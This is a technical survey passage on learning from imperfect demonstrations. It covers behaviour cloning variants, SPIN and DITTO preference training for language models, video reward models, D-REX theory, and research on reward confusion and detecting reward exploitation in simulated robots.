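As the radius increased, performance on the human data rose from the level of plain cloning, then fell and eventually dropped below it. Sagheb and Losey recommend scaling actions to a maximum length of 1, starting with a small radius and increasing it gradually, usually to between 0.2 and 0.5. They used 0.4 in most experiments. Someone has to judge whether the robot is improving as the radius increases, so choosing the radius well may require some of the testing or human feedback that the training avoids.

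Simplifying could also remove useful detail. Park and Levine (2026) note in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that cloned policies often keep improving in practice even as they overfit the recordings. If small variations in a skilled person's movements matter to the task, smoothing them out would make the robot perform worse.

### Air hockey

The same 20 people also used a joystick to make a real robot arm hit a puck across an air hockey table. After a few minutes of practice, each recorded two minutes of play, which included missed and off-centre shots. Sagheb and Losey pooled these recordings and trained each method on random samples of five sizes, equivalent to between 10 and 160 seconds of play. They retrained every policy ten times at each size.

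| Measure | Plain cloning | Weighted-BC | BCND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of hits | Counter-BC better | Counter-BC better | Counter-BC better |
| Time per hit | Counter-BC better | Counter-BC better | Counter-BC better |
| Distance moved per hit | Counter-BC better | No significant difference | Counter-BC better |

Weighted-BC did well on distance because its robots stayed near their starting position and often missed the puck. If a robot never hit the puck, the distance per hit was the total distance it moved, so an idle robot could score well.

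This is good evidence that Counter-BC can use a small amount of imperfect human data better than these alternatives. But the 50 runs per method all drew on the same 20 people, so the significance tests don't show how much results would vary with other teachers. The study also doesn't include the participants' own hit rates, so it can't show that the robot played better than they did.

### Repairing the recordings

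A newer offline method repairs the data before training the policy. In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) use neural networks to compress the recorded states and actions, and flag the half of the examples that stand out most from similar ones. They then train two diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step, on the remaining examples. One repairs suspect actions using the state, and the other repairs suspect states using the action. Any cloning method can then learn from the repaired recordings.

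They report better results than existing methods on robot arms, robot hands and walking robots, including when the noise was biased. But they assume that noise affects each recorded state or action with only a small probability, and that at least half the data is clean. A mistake in every demonstration wouldn't stand out. If the coffee user occasionally got the levelling rotation right, that rotation might be the outlier, and the model could change it into the usual mistake. To reduce a similar risk with rare but essential actions, such as grasping an object, the researchers compare each example only with its nearest neighbours.

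Pan and colleagues' method can handle a systematic mistake that some demonstrators make more often than others, but offline recordings alone are not enough. The method also uses expert answers, and the robot has to practise in the environment. One expert answer worked about as well as the five they used in their main experiments.

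## The same comparison in language models and in robot rewards learned from video

A text can also be a trajectory. When a language model replies to a request, the request is the starting state, each word the model adds is an action, and the model is the policy. If the demonstrations are a few emails that someone has written, behaviour cloning means training the model to make those emails more probable, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

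A language model can write any number of replies to the same request, so alternatives are easy to produce. The methods SPIN and DITTO pair the demonstrated reply with the model's own replies, label the demonstrated one as better, and train the model on these pairs.

### Training on pairs without a separate reward

Both methods use the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is T-REX's pairwise loss with the reward written in terms of the policy. Suppose a model maximises a reward r but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The best policy is then

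π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / α)

Here x is the request, y is the reply and α sets the size of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = α · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c(x)

So a reply has a high implied reward if the trained model is much more likely to write it than the reference model was. The term c(x) is the same for every reply to a request and cancels within a pair. For a better reply y and a worse reply y′, the loss is

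−log s(α · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − α · log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)])

where s(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

For example, if both emails are 200 words long and training makes each word of the user's email 5% more probable and each word of the model's email 5% less probable, the two logarithms are about 10 and −10. With α = 0.05, the implied rewards differ by 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the probability that the user's email is better rises from 50% to 73%. SFT would only raise the probability of the user's email.

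### SPIN: the dataset's answer against the model's

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduce SPIN. They start with a model of 7 billion parameters that SFT has already trained on a large set of requests and answers. One round works as follows:

1. The model writes its own answer to each of 50,000 requests from that dataset.
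2. The program pairs each of these answers with the dataset's answer to the same request, and labels the dataset's answer as better.
3. The model trains on the pairs with the loss above. The reference is the model as it was at the start of the round.
4. The new model writes the answers for the next round.

From the second round on, training also includes the previous round's pairs, which makes 100,000.

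One request asks how people in Southampton commute. The dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about having no current data and gives buses as the usual choice. The model's answer gives exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which Chen and colleagues suspect the model made up. After one round, the model's answer no longer contains percentages.

They measured the average score on six standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness:

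| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT (the starting model) | 58.14 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 |
| SPIN, one round | 60.80 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 62.12 |
| SPIN, three rounds | 62.97 |
| SPIN, four rounds | 63.16 |
| DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 61.31 |

More SFT on the same kind of data made the model slightly worse, while comparing that data with the model's own answers improved it by 5 points. With the comparison, its score on school maths problems rose from 26.8 to 39.0, but its score on a broad knowledge test fell by about a point.

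The dataset's answers, which Chen and colleagues describe as human, come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. The experiment therefore shows a small model learning more from the answers of another, probably stronger, model. It doesn't test SPIN on answers from ordinary people, some of which would be worse than the small model's own.

### Why SPIN stops at the demonstrations

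Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training can settle only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. They acknowledge that this puts a ceiling on performance. They also derive what one round does if training finds the exact minimum of the loss:

new probability ∝ old probability · (dataset's probability / old probability)^(1/α)

As an illustration, suppose 80% of a user's emails get to the point in the first sentence, and only 20% of the model's do. The formula gives these percentages for the model:

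| Round | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 74% | 80% | 98% |

With α = 2, the model approaches the user's 80% from below, and with α = 1 it gets there in one round. With α = 0.5, the first round overshoots 80%, so the model gets to the point more often than the user does. If the user wants emails that get to the point, the model has improved on the demonstrations. But the second round still labels the user's emails as better, although more of them ramble than the model's, and this pushes the model back to 20%.

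Chen and colleagues first set α to 0.1, where exact solutions would swing even further, but two passes through the data presumably stop well short of the exact solution. They raised α to 5 for the last round, when the model was close to converging.

### DITTO: a handful of examples

SPIN needs thousands of answers, which no single user would write. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, wanted a model to write like a particular person after seeing fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, also uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

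1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the user's examples, stopping before it memorises them. This version stays the reference throughout.
2. Have the current model write ten replies to the request behind each example. Seven examples give 70 replies.
3. Draw batches of about 24 pairs in the proportions below.
4. Update the model with the DPO loss for ten steps, then go back to step 2. In the experiments, training took 40 steps in total.

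| Labelled better | Labelled worse | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The user's example | A reply from the latest checkpoint | 70% |
| The user's example | A reply from an earlier checkpoint | 20% |
| A reply from a newer checkpoint | A reply from an older checkpoint | 10% |

The pairs in the last row rank alternatives against each other, as D-REX does with noise levels. This ranking relies on each round improving the model, which Shaikh and colleagues don't guarantee but found was usually true.

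They trained separate models for 20 authors, using seven texts from each. GPT-4 then judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the author's other writing. When both texts were by people, it identified the right author 82% of the time. In a separate study, 16 people each wrote or edited four emails and then chose between replies from different methods without knowing which was which. The win rates were:

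| Method | Emails and blog posts | News articles | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4 shown the examples | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 without the examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |

DITTO's lead was significant in every comparison except the one on emails and blog posts against GPT-4 with examples. Participants in the user study could also write their own instructions for GPT-4, and the resulting outputs won 46.9% of the time, although many participants were PhD students who knew how to prompt language models. The first few extra examples brought most of the benefit. On emails and blog posts, three examples improved the win rate by 11.9% relative to one, and seven improved it by 15.4%.

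Shaikh and colleagues also tested the method with parts changed or removed. On emails and blog posts, the full version won 70.1% of comparisons. Updating the reference every round, as SPIN does, reduced this to 45.8%, and generating all the alternatives at the start reduced it to 57.3%. Generating new alternatives during training and keeping the reference fixed therefore matter a lot when there are few examples. Leaving out the pairs that rank checkpoints lowered the win rate by only 2 points, about the size of the standard error in the main results.

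### Can DITTO write better than the user?

None of these tests could have shown that a model wrote better than the person it learned from. GPT-4 judged resemblance to the author, so the author's own text would have been the ideal answer. Participants in the user study compared the different methods' emails with each other, but not with emails they had written themselves for the same requests.

Shaikh and colleagues do give a condition under which DITTO's policy π̂ is certain to earn more than the demonstrations:

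J(π\*) − r_demo > α · KL(π̂ ‖ π\*) − α · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref)

Here r_demo is the demonstrations' average reward, π\* is the best policy after the penalty for leaving the reference, J(π\*) is its reward minus that penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Every step of the proof also works in reverse, so the condition only restates that π̂ earns more than the demonstrations. Checking it requires the true reward. The condition also fits badly with the paper's argument for the pairs. That argument defines the user as someone whose writing maximises expected reward, so no model could beat the user on average.

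In practice, the user's text is labelled as better in nine pairs out of ten, whatever the model writes, so training would pull a model that had surpassed the user back toward the user's level, much as in the SPIN example. The remaining pairs, which rank newer checkpoints above older ones, could in principle extend an improvement beyond that level. But once the other pairs start making the model worse, the newer checkpoint is no longer better, and these labels are wrong too.

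DITTO can also reinforce a user's mistakes because of where its alternatives come from. D-REX adds noise to a clone of the user, so its worse trajectories keep many of the user's habits. DITTO's alternatives instead come from a model that already writes fluently and has trained only briefly on the user's examples. If the user misspells a word in all four emails and the model spells it correctly, every such pair favours the misspelling. This will happen more often with a more capable starting model. It may suit someone who wants replies in their own voice, but it works against someone who wants to write better than they can.

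Training on the comparison can also damage abilities that the examples don't involve. One author's model solved 13% of the problems on a programming test, down from 31% before training. Some of the models replied to programming requests with "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues avoided the loss by switching off the personal part of the model for unrelated requests.

### ReWiND: playing a success backwards

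In robotics, researchers use generated alternatives to train reward models that score from video how well a robot is doing a task. Such a model needs examples of failure, but collections of robot demonstrations consist mostly of successes.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, make failures by rewinding. Their network receives an instruction and the video so far, and predicts how much of the task is complete. At frame t of a successful video with T frames, the correct answer is t/T. If the video doesn't match the instruction, the correct answer is zero throughout. To make a failure, the program picks a random frame i, cuts off everything after it, and adds the preceding k frames in reverse order. The loss for the reversed part is

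Σ [R(frames 1 to i, then back to i − t) − (i − t)/T]²

where the sum runs over t from 1 to k.

Suppose a ten-frame video shows a robot picking up a cup, with the grasp at frame 6. Rewinding three frames from the grasp gives the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3. The targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6, then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The reversed frames look as if the robot let go of the cup and withdrew, so the network learns to lower its score when the robot loses progress. Like SSRR, the network learns a specific value for each alternative instead of only the order within a pair.

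Rewinding can also produce impossible scenes, such as spilled coffee flowing back into a cup. Zhang and colleagues argue that these do no harm because the robot will never encounter them. A more serious limitation for the coffee user is that the reversed frames show the cup at the same angles as the originals. Rewinding can therefore teach the network that moving away from the destination is bad, but not that tilting the cup is bad.

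#### What rewinding improved

Zhang and colleagues trained the network on about five demonstrations for each of 20 simulated tasks, plus a large public collection of robot videos. They tested whether it could rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order on 17 new tasks. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order, was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. This is fairly direct evidence that training on artificial failures helps the network judge real ones, though the test was in simulation and used two attempts of each kind per task.

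Another reward model, Video-Language Critic, learns from successful videos that later frames should score higher than earlier ones. In new demonstrations, its scores rose fairly consistently over time (0.62), but it scored −0.18 on the ranking of failed and successful attempts. The two models differ in more than rewinding, so rewinding may not explain the whole gap.

Policies trained with ReWiND's reward succeeded 79% of the time on eight new simulated tasks, about twice the rate with Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice per task raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68% with ReWiND, and from 8% to 10% with Video-Language Critic.

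During practice on the real robot, a person also had to signal each success, which earned a bonus. ReWiND therefore learns from human feedback as well as demonstrations. In simulation, however, policies that practised with only the success bonus had success rates near zero, so most of ReWiND's success there came from the learned reward.

### RoboReward: changing the instruction or cutting the video

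In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) object that rewinding ignores what the demonstration shows. They train vision-language models, which take in images and text, to score a finished attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Every successful demonstration gets a 5, and the program makes lower-scoring examples from it in two ways.

Relabelling pairs the same video with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the new instruction is to place the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it is to clean the pot. The robot's behaviour is the same, but it no longer does what the instruction asks. Clipping keeps the original instruction and ends the video early, usually before the robot has finished. If the last few seconds only show the arm moving away, the shortened video may still show a success.

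The scores therefore need checking, so GPT-5 mini rejects examples whose score looks wrong. It also describes the videos and plans the new instructions. About a sixth of the training data comes from RoboArena, a collection of real attempts by one type of robot arm, scored by people. RoboReward thus relies on outside judgement much more than ReWiND does.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 examples that people had checked. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.665 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.892 for the same model before this training. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, possibly because it was used to plan and check many of the labels.

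They also trained the smaller model without some of the generated failures:

| Training data | Error on all examples | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and RoboArena | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus relabelled and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Without generated failures, training made the model worse overall than it was before. This is unsurprising, since every training video from most of the robots had a score of 5. But most of the failures in the full test were also made by relabelling and clipping, which gave an advantage to the models trained on such examples. On RoboArena, which contains natural failures, training on generated failures made almost no difference. The table is good evidence that a reward model needs to be trained on failures, but weak evidence that these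 artificial failures prepare it for natural ones on other robots.

The tests on a real robot are more encouraging. A robot arm practised two tasks with rewards from different sources, and Lee and colleagues measured its success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
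| A person | 75% | 90% |

In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The experiments with S3RR and LERP showed no reliable link. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned policies that had already learned from demonstrations, so training was less likely to reach strange behaviour that the reward model scores too highly.

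### Full marks for every demonstration

ReWiND's target reaches 1 at the end of every demonstration, and RoboReward gives every successful demonstration a 5. A robot that practises with these rewards can become much more reliable. But if the demonstrations include the coffee user's tilted carry, that carry gets the maximum score, so a level carry can't score higher.

Both methods assume that the demonstrations are successful, and neither is designed to improve on them. *Large Reward Models* (2026) cites two later reward models: Robometer, which uses comparisons between trajectories, and Dream2Reward, which learns from successful demonstrations.

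## When the learned reward improves on the demonstration and when it misleads

To carry the cup straighter than the user did, the robot needs a reward that scores a straighter carry higher. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove how much error the reward can contain while still guaranteeing an improvement on the demonstrations.

### How much error the reward can contain

Their Theorem 1 writes the true reward of a state as the learned reward plus an error:

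R\*(s) = w · φ(s) + ε(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and w lists their weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let π\* be the best policy under the true reward, π̂ the policy the robot learns, and D the demonstrations. The robot's expected true return exceeds the demonstrations' average if

J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2 · max|ε| / (1 − γ)

J is the true return, so the left side is the demonstrator's shortfall. On the right, max|ε| is the largest error in any state and γ is the discount. The feature mismatch, ε_Φ, compares how much of each feature π\* and π̂ accumulate over a discounted run, and takes the largest difference. The proof bounds the robot's own shortfall, J(π\*) − J(π̂):

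1. Split the robot's shortfall into a part from the learned reward and a part from the error.
2. The learned reward contributes w times the difference in accumulated features. Since the absolute weights add up to at most 1, this can't exceed ε_Φ.
3. Over a discounted run, the errors add up to at most max|ε| / (1 − γ). At worst, the learned reward underrates the best policy by that much and overrates the robot's policy by the same amount, which gives the factor of 2.
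4. The robot's shortfall is therefore at most the right side of the condition. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than that, the robot does better than the demonstrator.

With γ = 0.99 and a largest error of 0.01, the error term is 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, so the demonstrator must fall short by more than 2 plus the mismatch. If features range from 0 to 1, returns under the learned reward can't exceed 100, so 2 is a modest requirement. But the error term rises to 20 if the largest error is 0.1, or if γ is 0.999 and the largest error is still 0.01.

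The theorem doesn't guarantee improvement on a demonstrator who falls short by only 1, and the robot could end up worse than that person. The theorem seems to favour poor demonstrators because it takes the reward error as given. In practice, a worse demonstrator probably produces a worse clone and more wrong labels, which would increase the error.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A reward that overrates every state by 0.01 ranks policies correctly if all runs have the same length, but the theorem still includes a penalty of 2 for this error. A large mismatch can also be harmless, for example if the best policy carries the cup around an obstacle on the left and the robot goes around equally well on the right. The mismatch term is unnecessary if π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward, because no other policy can score higher and the contribution in step 2 is therefore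 zero or negative.

Nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward, because the shortfall, the error and π\* all depend on it. The theorem also isn't specific to noise or comparisons. It is still encouraging for the coffee user, because Brown and colleagues point out that the robot and the demonstrator need the same states but not the same actions. A robot that controls every joint directly can therefore do better than the joystick allowed.

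### How far comparisons narrow the reward

Comparisons should reduce the reward error. Proposition 1 covers the earlier example, where the user puts the cup on the table rather than on the floor or a laptop. A reward that explains only this choice can assign the same value to the floor and the laptop, which matters if the table is no longer available. A ranking of all three prevents this tie.

Proposition 2 generalises this to rewards that are weighted sums. If trajectory ξ is better than ξ′, the weights must satisfy

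w · [Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)] > 0

This is a half-space constraint because it rules out all weights on one side of a plane. Knowing the best policy gives one constraint for each other policy. A complete ranking adds constraints among the other policies, so the set of remaining rewards is either smaller or the same. The proposition assumes that the learner knows the best policy, but D-REX ranks only runs of an imperfect clone.

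Corollary 1 gives the number of random constraints that would remove x% of the wrong rewards:

k = log₂[1 / (1 − x/100)]

By this formula, removing 90% of the wrong rewards takes about 3.3 comparisons. The formula relies on each comparison halving the wrong rewards that are left, which is only approximately true, because wrong rewards that resemble the true one survive most comparisons. If there are two features, and the constraints and candidate weights are both spread evenly over all directions, an average of 1 / (k + 1) of the candidates remain after k comparisons, so removing 90% takes nine comparisons.

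Generated alternatives rule out far fewer rewards than random constraints would. In the earlier example of graded noise, the cup tilted more and covered less distance as noise rose. The six pairs of noise levels therefore give similar constraints, and together they leave 41% of the possible weight directions, compared with 50% after one comparison. Over a third of the remaining directions reward tilt, and they still fit the comparisons because they also reward distance. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that drawing random constraints on the true reward is infeasible, and offer noise as a heuristic for getting variety.

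### What a known limit on the shortfall adds

D-REX labels which of two runs is worse, but not by how much. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani and colleagues instead study a learner that observes an optimal expert and several weaker ones, and is given an upper limit ξ on how far each weaker expert falls short.

Suppose an optimal expert and a weaker expert each choose between two actions, A and B, with rewards between 0 and 1. The optimal expert takes A and the weaker expert takes B. The optimal expert's choice shows that A is worth at least as much as B, which leaves half of all possible pairs of rewards. If the weaker expert falls short by at most 0.1, A can be worth at most 0.1 more than B, and only 9.5% of all pairs remain.

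Weaker experts help most when they act differently from the optimal expert but perform almost as well. They add no information if they act identically, or if the limit on how far they fall short of optimal is 1 / (1 − γ) or more, since no policy can fall further short than that. Poiani and colleagues prove that finding the set of possible rewards with weaker experts included is at least as hard as with a single expert, and can take many more samples if the weaker experts act randomly.

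The coffee user has no optimal expert to supply the other half of the comparison. But knowing the most that 25% noise could reduce performance would similarly limit how much weight the reward could give to tilt. SSRR estimates such reductions, but it does so using a provisional reward that may be wrong.

### The alternatives have to be worse

All these arguments assume that the comparisons are correct under the true reward. To see what happens when they aren't, take the learning rule of Jonnavittula and Losey with β = 5 and even odds between "keep upright" and "spill". The user's carry keeps 0.25 of the coffee, and only the two alternatives vary:

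| Fractions the alternatives keep | Belief in "keep upright" after one demonstration | After three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 79% | 98% |
| 0 and 0.4 | 59% | 76% |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 21% | 2% |

With alternatives that keep 0.4 and 0.5, the robot draws the opposite conclusion from the same recording, and repetition makes it more confident in that conclusion. One better alternative does less harm here because the emptied cup is further from the demonstration than the carry that keeps 0.4.

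An alternative can be better than the demonstration when the user's mistake is persistent and the noise is small, or when a sparsity penalty removes too much of the movement. Ranking recordings of doing nothing last, as Brown and colleagues did in their Atari experiments, carries a similar risk. They note that doing nothing may be the best option in extremely risky situations. For example, a robot carrying a full cup should probably stand still while a child runs past, but it would learn from this ranking to keep moving.

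Evidence is mixed on how many wrong labels a learner can tolerate. T-REX still worked with about 15% of labels wrong on a simulated robot. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found much less tolerance on other tasks. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0 and 100% of its actions with random ones, as D-REX does with a cloned policy. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, which made 52,326 pairs.

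Unlike in D-REX, they labelled each pair using the true reward. When they replaced these labels with those of a simulated Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, but the resulting policies did much worse. Adding more pairs with the same share of errors seemed to make the policies even worse.

### They have to differ in what the user cares about

D-REX gives almost no weight to features that are equally common at every noise level, but these may include features that matter to the user and that the noise doesn't affect. Suppose the user also wants the cup kept away from a laptop at the far end of the table. If neither the demonstrations nor their noisy versions go near the laptop, the learned weight on distance from it stays close to zero. The robot might then carry the coffee over the laptop if that route is slightly shorter.

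The reward network's input also has to include whatever distinguishes good behavior from bad. In one task from Tien and colleagues, a simulated robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon. The trained policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the input included everything relevant, but only 4.0% of the time when it left out information about the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

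A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward needed this information. The equivalent for the coffee task would be a camera that shows where the cup is but not how far it tilts.

### They should not differ in much else

Random actions make a motion jerky as well as tipping the cup. To see how this can mislead the learner, add jerkiness to the example of graded noise:

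| Noise | Size of the tilt | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Low | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Medium | 0.47 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.72 | 1.0 |

Over the six pairs, the better run has on average 0.17 less tilt and 0.5 less jerkiness. Starting from zero, the first update therefore penalises jerkiness about three times as heavily as tilt. Suppose a level carry covers the same distance as the user's but has a jerkiness of 0.3, because keeping the cup level takes quick corrections. Compared with the user's carry, it gains 0.4 × 0.17 = 0.07 in reward for less tilt and loses 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for more jerkiness. The learned reward is therefore higher for the user's smoother carry, even though it spills.

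More pairs of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because jerkiness alone ranks all the noise levels in the right order. A user may well want smooth motion too, but we can't tell from the data how much smoothness they would give up to keep the cup level.

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for learning a reward that depends on such accidental correlations. It describes a related failure in the video game CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin always on the right could learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

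Tien and colleagues observed reward confusion in a task where a robot arm had to touch a target. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. In the training data, high joint speeds happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards, so the network learned to give a small reward for speed. The policy then folded the arm and spun it very fast, which earned far more from that reward than reaching for the target would have.

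Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them also helped on other tasks, but not on feeding, where the main problem was a relevant feature.

### The reward has to hold up when the robot optimises it

In the main experiment, Tien and colleagues gave the reward network correct labels and full information about three tasks. For each task, they trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the true reward, averaging over three runs:

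| Measure | Reaching a target | Feeding | Scratching an itch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs ranked correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success of the policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward earned by the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

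The networks ranked unseen trajectories well, but policies that optimised the networks' scores often failed. The failing policies earned more learned reward than the successful ones, so poor optimisation wasn't the cause. The networks' training data included runs of a fully trained expert, whereas D-REX starts from a flawed clone and has to infer what better behaviour looks like.

In the feeding task, a sensible reward can go wrong outside the data. Most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions worked nearly as well as the distance between them. But a reward based on the signed difference keeps rising as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the person's head.

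The coffee robot could make the same mistake. If every recorded carry tilts to the right, the comparisons support "less tilt to the right" as well as "less tilt". If the learned reward is a weighted sum that uses the signed angle, it would keep rising as the cup passed upright, and the robot would tip the cup as far to the left as possible. The linear extrapolation that helps the robot exceed the demonstration would then cause a worse spill.

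More data of the same kind helped only on feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326. On scratching, success never exceeded 1.3%. Larger networks didn't reliably help either. In one comparison, the larger network matched the true reward more closely on the training trajectories but less closely on the states that the trained policies visited.

The simulated robot HalfCheetah was an exception, because its learned reward was roughly right with the two larger datasets. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward depending almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the network's inputs. D-REX, SSRR and LERP all reported some of their gains on HalfCheetah, so those gains are weaker evidence for tasks where the reward depends on several things.

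#### Keeping the policy near the data

Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data, with penalty weights from 0.01 to 10. This didn't help, and the policy learned to exploit the penalty as well. They also labelled ten trajectories from the latest policy and retrained both the reward and the policy, repeating this 50 times. The policy still performed poorly, even though the reward ranked test pairs accurately.

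The penalty could also stop a learner from improving on its demonstrations. A level carry is unlike anything in the coffee user's data, so a penalty strong enough to prevent strange behaviour could prevent the level carry too.

Recent theory supports the concern about coverage. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the regret of a policy that a learner derives in a new environment from an inferred reward. The bound is the average error on the data multiplied by a constant, and that constant is proportional to

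√κ / (1 − γ)

Here κ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy reaches a state and how often the data contain it. If κ is 100, the bound is ten times looser than with equal coverage. If the data contain no level carry, κ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Theorem 1 avoids this problem only by assuming a limit on the error in every state, including those outside the data.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same shift in language models. It proves an error bound for a reward model trained on data that match the situations where the learner uses it, and extends the bound to a method that reweights the data when they don't match. Reweighting could help if the relevant comparisons are rare, but it can't add comparisons that are missing from the data.

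### Checks without the true reward

The usual first check is whether the learned reward ranks held-out pairs correctly. This can show that the network has memorised its training pairs, but it gives little evidence about behaviour after optimisation. Tien and colleagues found that some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. The check is even weaker when the labels are generated, because agreeing with a wrong label counts as a success.

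A practitioner can also compare a sample of the alternatives with the demonstrations they came from. This would catch a generator that straightens the cup, but someone has to judge the pairs, and they can easily miss a feature that none of the alternatives changed.

#### Inspecting the reward and where the policy goes

For a reward network with named inputs, one can calculate how the score responds to a small change in each input at each moment. Tien and colleagues call the result a saliency map. For the reaching task, the map showed the bonus for joint speed. For the feeding task, it showed a nearly constant push in one direction, whereas the push from a correct reward would reverse once the spoon passed the mouth.

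To spot such errors, the practitioner has to know roughly how the true reward should behave. In the jerkiness example, a penalty on jerky motion would look reasonable. Camera images would make the map harder to interpret because a single pixel has no fixed meaning.

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish states in the training data from states the new policy visits. If it can do so easily, the policy is visiting states where the reward is untested. Tien and colleagues used this approach to estimate the divergence between the two sets of states. On the feeding task, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward's inputs included information about the food and 45.7 when they didn't.

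But the estimate isn't consistent enough to set a threshold. Removing irrelevant inputs lowered it from 18.7 to 8.6 on scratching but raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 on feeding. It also can't be used to tell an improvement from a failure, since both move the policy away from the data.

Watching the trained policy is a more direct test. Most people would notice an arm spinning in place or a spoon behind someone's head, but they might miss a rare failure. A bad policy running on a real robot could also do damage before anyone stopped it, so it is safer to watch the policy in simulation.

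#### Testing the policy against many possible rewards

A single learned reward doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which samples many rewards that fit the ranked trajectories. It first trains a network to extract features, then freezes the network and samples only the weights that combine the features. This method can produce 100,000 rewards in five minutes on a laptop.

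The practitioner can then score a policy under every sampled reward and examine the lowest scores, such as the worst 5%. A policy that exploits an error in some of the rewards should score badly under others, so Brown, Coleman and colleagues propose using these low scores to detect reward hacking. The rankings can come from people or from added noise.

This check can also reject a real improvement. In the example of graded noise, 41% of the weight directions for tilt and distance fit the six comparisons. A level carry beats the demonstration under only 61% of those directions, so a cautious practitioner who treats them as equally likely would keep the user's tilted carry. And if the sampled rewards all share the same errors in labels or features, a bad policy may score well under all of them.

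*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses sampled rewards to decide whether a robot needs more demonstrations. For each sample, the robot calculates its policy's regret as a share of the performance gap between the best policy and random actions. It stops asking for demonstrations when, for example, it is 95% confident that this regret is below a limit the user has set.

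They also account for the finite number of samples. With fewer than 59 independent samples, even the largest sampled regret isn't a safe estimate of the 95th percentile, because there is more than a 5% chance that every sample falls below that percentile. Successive samples from a method such as Metropolis–Hastings resemble each other, so in practice the robot needs more than 59.

In a small simulated grid with optimal demonstrations, the bounds were nearly always correct and came close to zero after five or six demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues also offer a version that tests whether the policy beats a given baseline by a chosen margin. If the baseline were a clone of the user, this would directly test whether the policy improves on the demonstrations, though only under the sampled rewards.

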